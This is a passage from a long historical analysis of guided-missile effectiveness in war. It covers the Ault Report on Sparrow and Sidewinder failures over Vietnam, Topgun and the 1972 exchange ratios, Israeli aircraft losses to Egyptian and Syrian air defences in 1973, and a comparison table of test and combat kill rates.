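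| Sparrow AIM-7E2, a "dogfight" version | 1968–73 | 281 | 34 | 12% |
| Sidewinder AIM-9G, Navy | 1972–73 | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| Sidewinder AIM-9J, Air Force | September to December 1972 | 31 attempts | 4 | 13% |

In four of the 31 attempts to fire the AIM-9J, the missile did not leave the aircraft. The Air Force had tested this version too before rushing it into service and found it more manoeuvrable than its predecessor, but again under tightly controlled conditions.

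### The inquiry

Admiral Thomas Moorer, the Navy's chief, ordered the inquiry on 24 July 1968 and put Captain Frank Ault in charge. Moorer wanted changes that would triple the Navy's success in air combat. Several earlier reviews had each looked at one part of the problem, such as training or the performance of a single ship, and kept making the same recommendations. Ault decided to examine every stage of a missile's life, from design to use in combat.

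Ault set up five teams. One asked whether manufacturers were delivering missiles built to specification, and another whether depots were passing them on to the ships in good order. A third looked at whether squadrons launched aircraft and missiles that worked. The fourth asked whether crews understood the weapon and whether it suited combat between fighters. The last examined the repair shops. In August more than 200 people from industry, the fleet and the Marine Corps met at Point Mugu, the Navy's missile centre in California, and identified slightly over 200 problems. The teams finished on 8 November. While they worked, the Navy fired 12 more Sparrows in combat, none of which shot down an aircraft.

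According to the abstract of the Ault Report, both services together fired almost 600 missiles between 17 June 1965 and 17 September 1968. The number of engagements is less certain, as the digitised text gives about 560 and later writers give nearly 360. If one firing attempt in ten produced a kill, there were about 60 kills, and the kill probability per engagement was about 11% for 560 engagements or 17% for 360.

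*Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967), the first volume of the Institute for Defense Analyses' Project Red Baron study, had already found that the services' running tallies disagreed, partly because people defined an engagement differently. The Pentagon's research office had asked for the study in 1966 to help it choose what to develop for future fighters, and Ault's team took much of its combat data from it. The volume explains that American fighters carried no recording devices and official reports left out too much, so joint Navy and Air Force teams interviewed the pilots. The published accounts left out their names to encourage frankness. By June 1967 the project had data on about 320 encounters, some of them only sightings.

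All five of Ault's questions concerned the American side. Enemy countermeasures were one item on the fourth team's long checklist. An inquiry designed this way was likely to find faults the Navy could correct, and its findings about what the North Vietnamese contributed are thin.

### Where the Sparrow's shots were lost

The most useful evidence in the report is a table that breaks a Sparrow shot into stages, much as the first section did for an invented missile. It compares new missiles fired in production tests, missiles from the fleet's stocks fired in training in the United States, and missiles fired in combat.

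| Stage | New missiles, tests | Fleet missiles, training | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's radar and missile controls work | 0.87 | 0.57 | not known separately |
| Missile works | 0.82 | 0.65 | not known separately |
| Both of the above | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Rocket motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew makes no error | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Success per firing attempt | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

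The last row is the product of the four rows above it. The combat figure of 0.13 is higher than the 8% in Angevine's data. One possible reason is that the stages end at the fuze, so a missile that exploded in the right place without destroying the aircraft may have counted as a success.

Manufacturing problems explain why even a new Sparrow, fired under test conditions, failed more than four times in ten. Ault's team blamed the Navy's contracts as much as its suppliers. Under fixed-price contracts, companies delivered the quality that the Navy had specified in detail and paid for, but the Navy often set goals for quality when it should have set requirements. The radar and missile controls of the newest Phantom averaged only five to ten hours between failures. Engineers had planned studies to make both the controls and the Sparrow more reliable, but those studies were severely cut back for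 lack of money.

The largest loss came next, between the factory and the fleet. A fighter carried the same Sparrow through many flights before anyone fired it, and each flight shook the electronics. Until July 1968 the Navy had no overhaul programme for the missile controls on its older Phantoms. A carrier that sent back a faulty guidance unit waited 270 to 296 days for a working one. The Ault Report noted that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs," and the sailors who loaded both had too little training in the difference.

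In combat, one in four Sparrow motors never lit. Engineers had designed the missile to slide off a rail, but the Phantom pushed it clear of the aircraft before the motor was supposed to ignite, and the team found that this extra complexity caused most of the misfires. If two fighters in a formation transmitted on nearly the same frequency, one's beam could also confuse the guidance of the other's missile or set off its fuze early. The report's summary discusses this accidental jamming a good deal but attributes no misses to North Vietnamese jamming or decoys.

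The crew stage fell from 0.96 in training to 0.68 in combat, the biggest drop of any stage. The report's evidence on training overlaps here with its evidence on launch limits. The computer that told a Phantom crew when to fire assumed a large bomber flying straight at high altitude. It was wrong against a small fighter near the ground, so crews judged the range by what the team called "eyeball and intuition". The displays were also inside the cockpit, where a pilot watching an enemy aircraft could not look at them. Experienced pilots from a Navy test squadron flew mock combat on an instrumented range that tracked every aircraft, and they took about half of their simulated shots from outside the missile's limits. Ordinary crews had practised less, and many had fired very few live missiles. Some squadrons had sailed for Vietnam with aircraft that had never fired one.

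The rules for opening fire made the problem worse. *Ault Report*, a post on the pilots' forum Air Warriors, points out that pilots had to identify an aircraft by sight before shooting, which brought a fighter built for long range into a close fight. The rule had a good reason, since the sky over North Vietnam was full of American aircraft, and Red Baron's interviewers heard that fighters often intercepted radar contacts that proved to be friendly. But it also took away the Sparrow's main advantage, because by the time a pilot could make out a MiG, he was often too close to fire, or the MiG had seen him and begun to turn. Rules of engagement appear in Ault's review plan but not among the main conclusions.

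### What the North Vietnamese did

North Vietnam began with a small, outdated fighter force. The Soviet Union supplied its first jets, 36 MiG-15s and MiG-17s, in February 1964, according to *Against the MiGs in Vietnam*. The MiG-17 carried guns and was slower than the Phantom, but it could out-turn any American fighter that slowed down to fight it. The MiG-21, which arrived in early 1966, was as fast as the Phantom and carried two heat-seeking missiles.

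At first these aircraft did only moderately well. By the end of July 1966 the Americans had shot down 19 MiG-17s and lost nine aircraft. The worst period for the MiGs was the spring of 1967. Red Baron counted 47 confirmed or probable kills in the 23 months before March of that year and 37 in six weeks of April and May. It pointed to two changes. American aircraft had begun to bomb the MiGs' airfields, and some Air Force Phantoms now carried a gun in a pod under the fuselage.

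Later in 1967 the North Vietnamese changed tactics. MiG-17s circled at low altitude along the routes that American bombers used and tried to draw the Phantoms into slow, turning fights. Ground controllers used radar to guide MiG-21s behind American formations, keeping them low to escape detection. The MiG-21s then climbed, made one fast pass, fired and left. Between August 1967 and February 1968 American fighters shot down five MiG-21s and lost 18 aircraft to them.

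American studies found that surprise decided many of these fights. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*, an Air Force fact sheet, reports that aircrews who were shot down "rarely saw the enemy aircraft". *The Shootdown of Trigger 4*, an Air Force reconstruction of a later battle from cockpit tapes and intelligence records, found that none of the three American crews shot down in it knew they were under attack until it was too late. General John Vogt, who later commanded the American air force in the theatre, attributed the MiGs' successes entirely to the way their radars were tied into the control of the fighters, according to *Making a MiG-Killer* on the aviation history website From Balloons to Drones.

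An ambush of this kind, like any attack on the launcher, does not lower the missile's kill probability per shot. Enemy pilots who stay low and turn hard do lower it, because they lead crews to fire from outside the missile's limits.

### How much of the shortfall was enemy action?

The stage table gives a rough upper limit on how much North Vietnamese tactics reduced the missiles' success rate. If only the rocket motor, which no North Vietnamese pilot could affect, had performed worse in combat than in training, the rate would have been 0.37 × 0.75 × 0.96 × 0.73, or 19%. If North Vietnamese tactics caused every extra crew error and guidance failure, they cut the rate from 19% to 13%, or by about a third. Faults present without any enemy had already cut it from 57% to 19%, or by two thirds.

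Other evidence supports the view that the enemy did not cause most of the shortfall. Sparrow did worse than Sidewinder in firings at home as well as in combat, which Ault's team attributed to Sparrow's complexity and its dependence on the aircraft's radar. Fuzes worked as often in combat as in training.

The arithmetic depends on how the analysts sorted the misses. They had pilots' memories but no telemetry, and could not even separate missile failures from failures of the launching aircraft. A miss against a MiG that turned hard could be recorded as a crew error or a guidance failure. The upper limit includes the miss in either case, because it attributes both categories to the enemy, but it leaves out such a miss if it was recorded as a fuze failure.

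The main reply to this case is that the tests had assumed a cooperative target. On this view, "error" is misleading because crews fired from outside the limits largely because the target was low and turning, while the designers had set those limits, and built the computer that displayed them, for bombers. The Ault Report supports both sides. It calls the choice of a high, straight-flying bomber as the design target "a primary reason" for the poor results, but concludes on the same page that poor reliability and maintenance mattered more than design.

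The two positions are compatible if we ask what better trials could have shown. The hard turn that North Vietnamese pilots used against the Sparrow is a countermeasure, but fighter pilots had been turning hard to escape attack since the First World War. The mock combat on the instrumented range reproduced the problem with no enemy present, and the Navy could have run the same exercise in 1963. It could also have fired missiles that had spent months at sea. Most of the gap between the Sparrow's test score and its combat score therefore counts as failure at first use.

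The change in North Vietnamese tactics during 1967, by contrast, looks like adaptation, and it turned a large American advantage into a deficit within months. Angevine's missile figures cover the whole campaign from 1965 to 1968, so they cannot show whether the kill probability per shot fell at the same time.

### Topgun and the bombing pause

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam on 31 October 1968 and resumed in 1972. The Navy and the Air Force had both done badly before the pause, flying the same main fighter against the same opponent, and they made different changes during it. Comparing their results after the pause is therefore close to a natural experiment on the effects of those changes.

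The Navy changed its training by opening an advanced fighter school, soon known as Topgun, at Miramar, California, late in 1968. Ault had recommended such a school, and the local training wing already had plans for one. The instructors, who had fought over Vietnam, flew small, agile aircraft that behaved like MiGs, so students practised against aircraft unlike their own. They taught crews to rely on the Sidewinder and avoid the Sparrow. By the middle of 1972, more than 200 naval aviators had taken the course and returned to their squadrons. American pilots also flew a real MiG-17 against American fighters. Woodford's *Have Drill/Have Ferry Tactical Evaluation* lists among the trials' aims finding out whether existing tactics worked against the MiG-17 and developing new ones where they did not.

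The Air Force mostly changed its equipment. It had concluded from Red Baron that its pilots needed better warning of MiGs, and it improved the Phantom, adding an internal gun in the F-4E. Its attempts to improve on the AIM-9B went badly. The first, its own heat-seeking Falcon missile, ran out of coolant two minutes after the crew armed it. Commanders withdrew it from their Phantoms in less than three months and rewired the aircraft to carry the old Sidewinder. Robin Olds, one of the most successful American fighter commanders of the war, wished he had had a gun but opposed fitting gun pods to his unit's Phantoms. According to From Balloons to Drones, he thought few of his pilots knew how to fight with a gun and the rest would get themselves killed trying. The Air Force considered better training during the war but decided it could not spare the aircraft or the time.

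The usual measure of the results is the exchange ratio, the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each aircraft lost to enemy fighters. It includes gun kills, so it does not directly measure how well the missiles performed. For both services combined, the ratio was 2.1 to 1 from 1965 to 1968. The Air Force's ratio in the Korean War had been 4.7 to 1 up to 1952 and 13.9 to 1 after that.

| Service | Period | MiGs shot down | Aircraft lost to MiGs | Ratio |
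|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | October 1967 to October 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Air Force | October 1967 to March 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Navy (Phantom squadrons) | January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 to 1 |
| Air Force | January 1972 to January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 to 1 |

Before the bombing pause, the two services had similar kill ratios. Afterwards the Navy's rose eightfold, while the Air Force's slightly less than doubled. Angevine says that the Air Force's ratio declined, but this is true only if the baseline is earlier than the last months before the pause. If both services had been equally likely to win each of these fights in 1972, a split at least this favourable to the Navy would have occurred by chance slightly less than 1% of the time. Air Force Phantom crews interviewed after the war named the Navy's training as the first reason for its success. Navy pilots returning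 from their second tour said that fighting MiGs was like training at Topgun, but against worse pilots.

The first weakness in the comparison is the counts. The Navy's figures for 1972 cover its Phantom squadrons, while the Air Force's appear to cover all of its aircraft. One more loss would have lowered the Navy's ratio from 12 to 8. According to the Air Force's official history, Futrell, Hasselwander and colleagues' *Aces and Aerial Victories* (1976), the service had no system for crediting kills in about the first year of the war. Angevine's earlier figures also come from different historians and conflict. He gives 24 MiGs shot down by all American aircraft from July 1967 to March 1968, but 27 by the Air Force alone in the last six of those months.

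The services differed in their missiles as well as their training. The Navy made 23 of its 24 kills with Sidewinders, and its AIM-9G version was much better than anything the Air Force had. The Air Force asked for the AIM-9G but found that it would not fit its launchers. The gap between 46% and 13% per shot must come partly from the missile and partly from crews who had learned when to fire it, but the records don't show how much each contributed. The Air Force still made 30 of its 48 kills with the Sparrow, although two thirds of the Sparrows that the two services fired malfunctioned.

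The Navy also had better warning. Its radar ships in the Gulf of Tonkin covered the coast, where it did much of its flying, and their controllers had trained with the fighter crews. Air Force formations flew further inland, with poorer coverage. In the summer of 1972 the Air Force opened a centre in Thailand, called Teaball, which combined radar tracks with intercepted North Vietnamese radio traffic and told pilots where the MiGs were. The Air Force's kill ratio rose to almost 4 to 1 for the rest of the war. Of the six aircraft it lost to MiGs in that period, three or four were lost while Teaball was out of order. This suggests that the ambushes depended on surprise, and that a warning system could make them less effective without any change in training.

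The two services' crews also differed in experience. Air Force policy was that nobody should have to go to Vietnam twice until everyone had gone once, so veterans went home after a year or 100 missions. Air Force pilots facing MiGs averaged more than 500 hours in their type of aircraft in 1965 but only 240 by June 1968. Navy crews came back for several cruises. They also fought in pairs in which either aircraft could shoot, while the Air Force flew in groups of four in which the leader did most of the shooting and the wingmen guarded him.

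Neither repeated cruises nor fighting in pairs can alone explain the jump, because Navy crews were already doing both before the pause, when their ratio was 1.5 to 1. The same applies to the better radar on Navy ships, which had been in place since early 1967. The new Sidewinder is harder to rule out, because it came into wide use during the same years as Topgun. Comparing Topgun graduates with other Navy crews who carried the same missile would separate the two effects, but with only 24 kills to divide between the groups, the result might be inconclusive.

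In October 1972, before it had such proof, the Air Force formed its first squadron of "aggressors", whose pilots flew small T-38 trainers and played the part of MiGs. Research had shown that most combat losses came in a pilot's first ten missions, so in 1975 the Air Force began Red Flag, exercises in Nevada meant to give every pilot the equivalent of those ten missions before going to war.

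## Loss records: Israeli aircraft against Egyptian and Syrian air defences in 1973

Ault's team could compare missiles fired at home with missiles fired in combat. Most accounts of the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war rely on a simpler record, the loss rate, which is the share of sorties (flights by a single aircraft) that end with the aircraft lost. Like the RAF's figures for missing bombers, the loss rate does not measure kill probability.

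Israeli strike aircraft disappointed Israel in 1973, after succeeding in battle six years earlier. In June 1967 Israel's air force destroyed most of the Egyptian and Syrian air forces in a morning, then attacked armies that had little protection against air attack. Egypt and Syria spent the next six years building air defences to counter it, with Soviet help.

### A warning in 1970

Egypt and Israel fought over the first part of that countermeasure in 1970, during a long exchange of raids along the Suez Canal. Soviet crews had arrived to operate missile batteries, which they moved closer to the canal through the summer. Their main missile was the SA-2, a large high-altitude weapon that American pilots had faced over North Vietnam. A ground radar tracked both the aircraft and the missile, and the battery steered the missile by radio.

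Soviet-operated missiles shot down two of Israel's new American F-4 Phantoms on 30 June and two more in July, according to HistoryNet. President Nixon had sent jamming pods, and American technicians had assured the pilots that the pods would protect them. Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history website and so a weak source, adds that American advisers told the pilots to fly high and close together so that their pods would form one electronic barrier. On 18 July a missile killed Shmuel Hetz, who commanded a Phantom squadron, during an attack flown this way. Pilots holding their places in a tight formation cannot turn hard, so the tactic is dangerous if the jamming fails.

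Time reported an explanation from Israeli technicians that summer. The new missiles used a different range of frequencies, which the jammers on Israeli aircraft could not pick up. The pilots assumed that their jammers would divert the missiles and began to evade too late. If this is right, carrying a jammer may have been more dangerous than having none, since a pilot without one would have turned sooner.

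Israel denied it at the time. The denial is weak evidence, because a government at war had reason not to tell Egypt where its jammers failed. JTA's *Israeli Jet Downed Third in Six Days* describes the American columnist Joseph Alsop's claim that a modified SA-2 with much better electronics had hit two of the jets, and speculation that the missile was the old model operated by Soviet experts. The losses were not large. *Airpower in 20th Century* puts them at five Phantoms in July and August, and Israeli attacks across the canal continued until the ceasefire on 7 August. Egypt then used the truce to move its missiles up to the canal.

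### What Egypt and Syria built

The fullest early assessment of the 1973 air war is *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), a CIA study released in 2012. It estimates that Egypt had about 30 SA-2, 20 SA-3 and 10 SA-6 firing units and more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns along the Suez Canal. The missiles could reach at least 15 nautical miles into Israeli-held Sinai. Syria had 37 missile battalions, 15 of them with SA-6s, and had moved batteries from its cities to the Golan Heights before the war.

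| Weapon | How it found the aircraft | Where it was most dangerous | Israeli answer in October 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-2 | Ground radar | High altitude | Jamming, mostly effective |
| SA-3 | Ground radar | Low and medium altitude | Jamming, mostly effective |
| SA-6 | Ground radar beam and a receiver in the missile | Low and medium altitude | Chaff and hard turns |
| SA-7, fired from the shoulder | Heat of the engine | Low altitude | Height and speed |
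| Guns | Radar or eyesight | Below about 10,000 feet | Height |

The variety mattered because the radars worked in many radio bands, and no fighter could carry enough jammers to cover them all. The weapons also overlapped in height, so a pilot who escaped one came within range of another. *Missiles and Aircraft (Part 2)*, a 1979 article in a South African military journal, gives an example. The SA-6 left its launcher at a shallow angle, so a pilot could try to attack it in a steep dive, but the dive brought him within range of the ZSU-23-4, a radar-controlled gun with four barrels that accompanied the missiles.

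The SA-6 travelled on a tracked vehicle that carried three missiles, so it could keep up with an army. Like the American Sparrow, it homed on a reflected radar beam, but the beam came from a radar on the ground. According to the CIA, Israel had no jammer for it. *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the United States Air Force* (Doyle, 2019) gives a slightly different account, quoting an American officer who remembered giving the Israelis a jamming-pod setting meant to distract the missile's receiver. The Israelis left it off because they feared that the SA-6 would home on the pod. After 1970 they also had reason to be wary of American assurances about jamming.

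Israeli pilots reported that the SA-6 would follow chaff instead of the aircraft, but the version of the A-4 Skyhawk that suffered the most losses had no chaff dispenser. Israel also had only 30 radar warning receivers for its fleet of about 230 Skyhawks.

### Tagar and Dugman 5

Israel's air force knew about these defences and had planned to destroy them with series of attacks timed to the second. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, the plans assumed that pilots would have time to attack the missile sites before doing anything else. The Israeli government gave up the chance to strike first because it believed that American support depended on its not starting the war. Egypt and Syria then attacked on two fronts at about 2 p.m. on 6 October, and Israeli aircraft had to go straight to the aid of outnumbered troops. The air force's commander, Binyamin Peled, told Henry Kissinger later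 that month that his pilots had had to do everything "in reverse order".

On the morning of 7 October the Israeli air force began Operation Tagar, its plan against the Egyptian air defences. The first phase struck airfields and some of the guns, to clear the way for attacks on the missiles. The air force did not carry out those attacks because commanders sent the aircraft north, where Syrian tanks were breaking through on the Golan.

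The Israeli air force attacked the Syrian missile sites on the same day in Operation Dugman 5. The SA-6 launchers had moved, and the Israelis did not know their new positions. The helicopters that should have jammed the Syrian radars had gone south and could not return in time. Desperate calls for support from ground commanders also drew effort away from the missile sites. Israel destroyed one battery and lost six Phantoms, and ten more were heavily damaged.

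According to Doyle, many senior Israeli air force officers thought that abandoning Tagar was the worst mistake of the war. Their case is plausible, since most of the Egyptian batteries were SA-2s and SA-3s, which were harder to move and which Israel could jam. Dugman 5 is the only evidence from that week of what a planned strike on the missiles could do, but it is poor evidence about Tagar because the Israelis flew it without two things the plan needed. Egypt also had far more batteries than Syria, so the Israelis might have lost many Phantoms even if Tagar had gone well.

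### The loss rates

The CIA analysts began with the usual measure, part of which they had to estimate. They knew that Israel had flown 75% of its ground-attack sorties against Egypt, and assumed the same split for its air patrols. They called the resulting figures illustrative. In the table, the figures for 10 to 24 October and the Syrian total of sorties are calculated from theirs.

| Front and period | Aircraft lost | Sorties | Loss rate |
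|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian, whole war | 51 | about 8,400, all kinds | 0.61% |
| Egyptian, 6–9 October | 32 | 1,897, all kinds | 1.69% |
| Egyptian, 10–24 October | 19 | about 6,500, all kinds | 0.29% |
| Syrian, whole war | 51 | about 2,800, all kinds | 1.80% |
| Syrian, 6–13 October | 43 | 1,541, strikes only | 2.79% |

By this measure the Egyptian defences did badly, and the analysts called their performance "dismal". Israel's loss rate on the Egyptian front was less than half its rate for the whole 1967 war, although the Egyptians now had nearly three times as many guns and more than six times as many missiles. They also had time to prepare, and the Israelis hardly attacked the defences in the first days. Even on 7 October, the worst day, Israel's loss rate there was 2.86% of sorties, compared with 3.9% on the first day in 1967.

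Israel lost aircraft three times as often over Syria as over Egypt, although both countries had the same types of missiles and similarly trained crews. The analysts attributed the difference mainly to the ground battle. Syrian tanks threatened Israeli towns, so Israeli pilots had to fly into the most heavily defended area whatever the risk. That area was also about half the size of the Egyptian one, which made it easier for the Syrians to guess where attacks would come. The figure of 2.79% is slightly too high for a strike loss rate, because the 43 losses include six Mirage fighters that were not on strikes. Without them, the rate is 2.4%.

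Over Egypt, the loss rate fell to about a sixth of its earlier level after 9 October because the Israelis had stopped attacking the canal bridges, around which the Egyptians had concentrated their defences, and not because the Egyptian missiles had become less effective. A very low loss rate can therefore mean either that the defences are weak or that they are keeping aircraft away.

### The damage that aircraft did not do

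For this reason the analysts proposed a second measure, the amount of damage the defences had prevented. An army uses air defences to protect its forces on the ground, and shooting down aircraft is only a means to that end.

Israeli pilots found that they could survive above 10,000 feet, where they were out of reach of most guns, could jam the SA-2 and SA-3, and usually saw an SA-6 launch in time to turn away. But height and evasive turns ruined their bombing accuracy. An unguided bomb dropped in level flight from 10,000 feet falls for about 25 seconds, so a 5 metre-per-second error in the pilot's estimate of his ground speed moves the impact by about 125 metres.

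Israeli pilots almost stopped making low attacks with napalm and cannon, which require a long, straight approach. Such attacks would have been very effective in the first day or two, when Egyptian infantry and trucks crowded into the bridgeheads. Pilots could also no longer circle over the battlefield to look for targets or direct artillery, as they had in 1967. The Egyptian bridges stayed in use, and convoys jammed at the approaches to the canal often went unharmed. Egypt's Third Army, which Israeli forces had cut off by the end of the war, still had about 200 working tanks on the east bank after four days of heavy bombing.

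The evidence for this measure is indirect, as the analysts admitted. Photographs from 1967 show roads choked with burnt vehicles, and those from 1973 seldom do. But the Egyptians were fleeing along a few roads in 1967 and were dug in across open desert in 1973, which would have reduced the damage even without missiles. The study also found that Israeli aircraft had destroyed too few tanks in 1967 to affect the outcome. The missiles mostly prevented the destruction of trucks and infantry, and the panic that unopposed air attack had caused.

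On 14 October Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the reach of their missiles, so the battle seems to test what Israeli aircraft could do against tanks without missile cover. Doyle calls the results decisive and says that ground and air attacks together destroyed 260 Egyptian tanks. The CIA figure is 200. Aircraft can have destroyed only a small part of either total if the study is right that 90% of the Arab tanks lost in the war fell to other tanks. Relying on missile cover also limited the Egyptians. Their war minister refused a proposal for helicopter raids on the Sinai passes, saying that he would never make his army fight beyond its missile umbrella, and this gave the Israelis time to mobilise.

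Israeli aircraft thus fell short more because the survivors could do so little than because the defences shot so many down. *Battlefield Air Interdiction in the 1973 Middle East War* (Brant, 1986) draws a conclusion for the US Army, arguing that close support of troops in contact with the enemy is a poor use of aircraft against dense defences and that attacks on reinforcements behind the front achieve more. Even these attacks need local control over the defences.

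### The case for stressing the early losses

Many accounts emphasise the first days, when Israeli losses looked catastrophic. On 9 October Israel's ambassador told Kissinger that Israel had lost 49 aircraft, including 14 Phantoms and 28 Skyhawks. *Missiles and Aircraft (Part 2)* gives 50 in the first three days. That is about half of Israel's losses on the two fronts in the whole war.

A US military team that visited Israel just after the ceasefire collected figures for 7 October, which Doyle reproduces. Israel lost seven Phantoms in 187 sorties that day (3.7%) and ten Skyhawks in 278 (3.6%). Its 85 Phantoms flew about 2.2 sorties each. At those rates, Israel would have lost half its Phantoms in a little over eight days. The defenders also damaged many aircraft that came home, and hit about one Phantom in four that day.

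The early losses also affected decisions in ways that the average loss rate for the war does not show. At dawn on 7 October an infantry commander on the Golan called for air support and watched Syrian missiles shoot down all four Skyhawks that came, and then two from the next flight. He asked for no more, which kept the loss rate down but left his men without air support.

These accounts and the CIA study mostly agree on the numbers but disagree about which days matter. *Missiles and Aircraft (Part 2)* observed in 1979 that writers who thought missiles had made the aircraft obsolete relied on evidence from the opening days, while those who thought aircraft had proved themselves relied on evidence from the end. The opening days deserve more weight in judging what Israel could expect of its aircraft, because its army needed them most then.

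Some of the larger numbers are wrong. *Accident McDonnell Douglas F-4E Phantom, Sunday 7 October 1973*, a user-written page on Aviation Safety Network, lists 30 Skyhawks lost that day, two more than the ambassador reported for the first three days. The official sources conflict too. The American team's report gives losses of up to 14 strike aircraft in the south in the first three hours, whereas the CIA counted 14 on the Egyptian front in the first two days. Brant had access to classified statistics and found that they disagreed with each other as much as the public ones did.

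The causes of the losses are also less clear than the missiles' reputation suggests. The CIA counted 109 Israeli aircraft of all types lost, 81 of them to ground defences. Large missiles shot down 40, guns 31, the SA-7 four, and a mixture of missiles and guns six. But according to Israeli combat reports, many of the aircraft shot down by guns were flying low to avoid the missiles, so the missiles contributed to more losses than they caused directly.

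The SA-7 hit far more aircraft than it destroyed. At least 26 Skyhawks returned after being hit, because the missile's small warhead exploded at the tail, near the hottest part of the engine. The Israelis lengthened the tail pipe to move the explosion further back, which made a hit less likely to destroy the aircraft but did not prevent hits.

### Tanks against missile sites

Israel made its first large gap in the Egyptian air defences with ground troops. Its forces crossed the canal on the night of 15 October. General Avraham Adan, who commanded an armoured division there, asked for air support against a fortified position and learned that missile batteries made air strikes impossible. He proposed raiding the batteries. His tanks destroyed one site, the Egyptians pulled others back, and the next day aircraft attacked the position that had held him up.

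Israeli air activity peaked between 18 and 22 October. The loss rate had clearly improved by then, but sources differ on how much. The American team counted four aircraft lost in 2,261 strike sorties over the Egyptian front from 16 October to the end of the war, a rate of 0.2%. The CIA counted six lost in 263 strike sorties on 18 October alone, and none in 357 the next day. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Air Force* credits the air force with destroying 32 Egyptian missile sites over the war, while the CIA study credits ground forces with many of the sites on the west bank of the canal. Pilots had also learned safer tactics by then, so the tanks were not the only reason losses fell.

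No Israeli ground force broke into the Syrian defences in the same way. *Missiles and Aircraft (Part 2)* says the Israeli air force eventually destroyed most of them, but the CIA analysts concluded that it never broke them down, and the American team's figures support that conclusion. On 17 October Skyhawks flew 155 sorties against Egypt without loss, but two were lost in nine sorties against Syria. After that the Israelis almost stopped sending Skyhawks to Syria.

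### The Hawk without an opponent's countermeasures

Israel also had a radar-guided missile, the American Hawk, which, like the SA-6, homed on radar signals reflected from its target. It reportedly shot down 22 Arab aircraft in 32 engagements, a kill probability of 69% per engagement. These are Israel's own figures, and the rate per missile fired could be lower.

The CIA analysts attributed the Hawk's success to well-trained Israeli crews who maintained their equipment well, and to attackers who carried no jammers and showed little tactical skill. The attackers flew into defended areas with fewer precautions than the Israelis took and seldom varied their approach. The Hawk's score therefore resembles a test result more than a measure of its performance against jamming. The Egyptians did try one countermeasure, attacking the launchers, and damaged at least two Hawk sites.

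### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

Israel attacked Syrian missiles again in June 1982, during its invasion of Lebanon. Syria had 19 batteries in the Bekaa Valley, mostly SA-6s, and some had been there for more than a year. On 9 June the Israelis sent unmanned decoys ahead of their aircraft. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the decoys, which revealed the radars' positions and used up missiles that took time to reload. Israel then fired radar-homing missiles, and aircraft followed with bombs. By most accounts it destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that day and lost no aircraft to them. Israeli fighters shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft within a few days. Doyle compares this one-sided victory to Israel's in 1967.

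The SA-6's advantage had therefore decayed in nine years. Israel could not jam the missile in 1973, but by 1982 it could destroy the batteries in an afternoon. The Israelis had captured SA-6 equipment in 1973, which gave them a chance to study it. But they also had advantages in 1982 that had nothing to do with the missile's design. They chose the day, they faced 19 batteries instead of two national networks, and no enemy army was breaking through their lines. They also knew where the batteries were, because Syrian crews had seldom moved them, whereas Dugman 5 had failed partly because the launchers were no longer where the Israelis expected.

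The importance of the crews' habits became clearer in 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia. Serbian SA-6 crews kept moving and rarely switched on their radars, and they lost few batteries to a much stronger air force. The crews shot down almost nothing, but NATO pilots spent most of the campaign above 15,000 feet.

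## Firing records: guided missiles on the test range and in war

Firing records count the missiles crews launched and the targets they destroyed, which gives a kill probability per shot. A loss rate counts flights, so it cannot show how often a missile hit. In a few cases, firing records also allow a comparison of the same missile's results in combat and in tests.

Every percentage in the table below is per missile fired. The figures for Sparrow and Sidewinder come from *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, published by CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, and the test figures beside them come from Angevine. Werrell's *Archie to SAM*, a history of ground-based air defence, covers the missiles fired from the ground over Vietnam and the Shrike, an American missile that homes on radar transmissions. Kopp's *Surface to Air Missile Effectiveness in Past Conflicts*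 (2010) gives the number of HARMs, the Shrike's faster successor. The rows for the AIM-9L, a Sidewinder that could home on an aircraft from the front, and the AMRAAM, which carries its own small radar, rest on widely repeated tallies and are approximate. Empty cells mean there is no published figure, or none worth trusting.

| Missile and war | Test or predicted | In combat | Fired | Enemy | Countermeasures | Source |
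|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, Vietnam, 1965–68 | 71% | 8% | 340 | North Vietnamese MiGs | Hard turns, low flight | Angevine, CSBA |
| Sidewinder, Vietnam, 1965–68 | 65% | 16% | 187 | North Vietnamese MiGs | Hard turns | Angevine, CSBA |
| Sparrow, Vietnam, 1972–73 | | 11% | | North Vietnamese MiGs | Hard turns, low flight | CSBA |
| Sidewinder, Vietnam, 1972–73 | | 19% | | North Vietnamese MiGs | Hard turns | CSBA |
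| Sidewinder AIM-9L, Falklands, 1982 | | 60–75% | about 26 | Argentine aircraft | Very few | Common tallies |
| Sparrow, Gulf War, 1991 | | 51% | | Iraqi aircraft | Few | CSBA |
| Sidewinder, Gulf War, 1991 | | 67% | | Iraqi aircraft | Few | CSBA |
| AMRAAM, 1992 to about 2008 | | 59% | 17 | Mostly Iraqi and Serbian aircraft | None known | Common tallies |
| SA-2, North Vietnam, 1965–68 | | about 2% | 5,366–6,037 | American aircraft | Jamming, hard turns, Shrike | Werrell |
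| SA-7, South Vietnam, 1972 | | 7% | 351 | American aircraft and helicopters | Flares, height, speed | Werrell |
| Shrike, Vietnam, 1966 | | 28% | | SA-2 radars | Few at first | Werrell |
| Shrike, Vietnam, early 1967 | | 18% | | SA-2 radars | Switching off, decoy signals | Werrell |
| HARM, Kosovo, 1999 | | | 743 | Serbian radars | Switching off, moving | Kopp |

Only the first two rows have both a test score and a combat score. The Sparrow's combat score was about one-ninth of its score in operational tests, and the Sidewinder's was about a quarter. CSBA reports 27 "hits" for the Sparrow and Angevine reports 27 "kills", so the two words seem to mean the same thing here.

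### Why test ranges give higher scores

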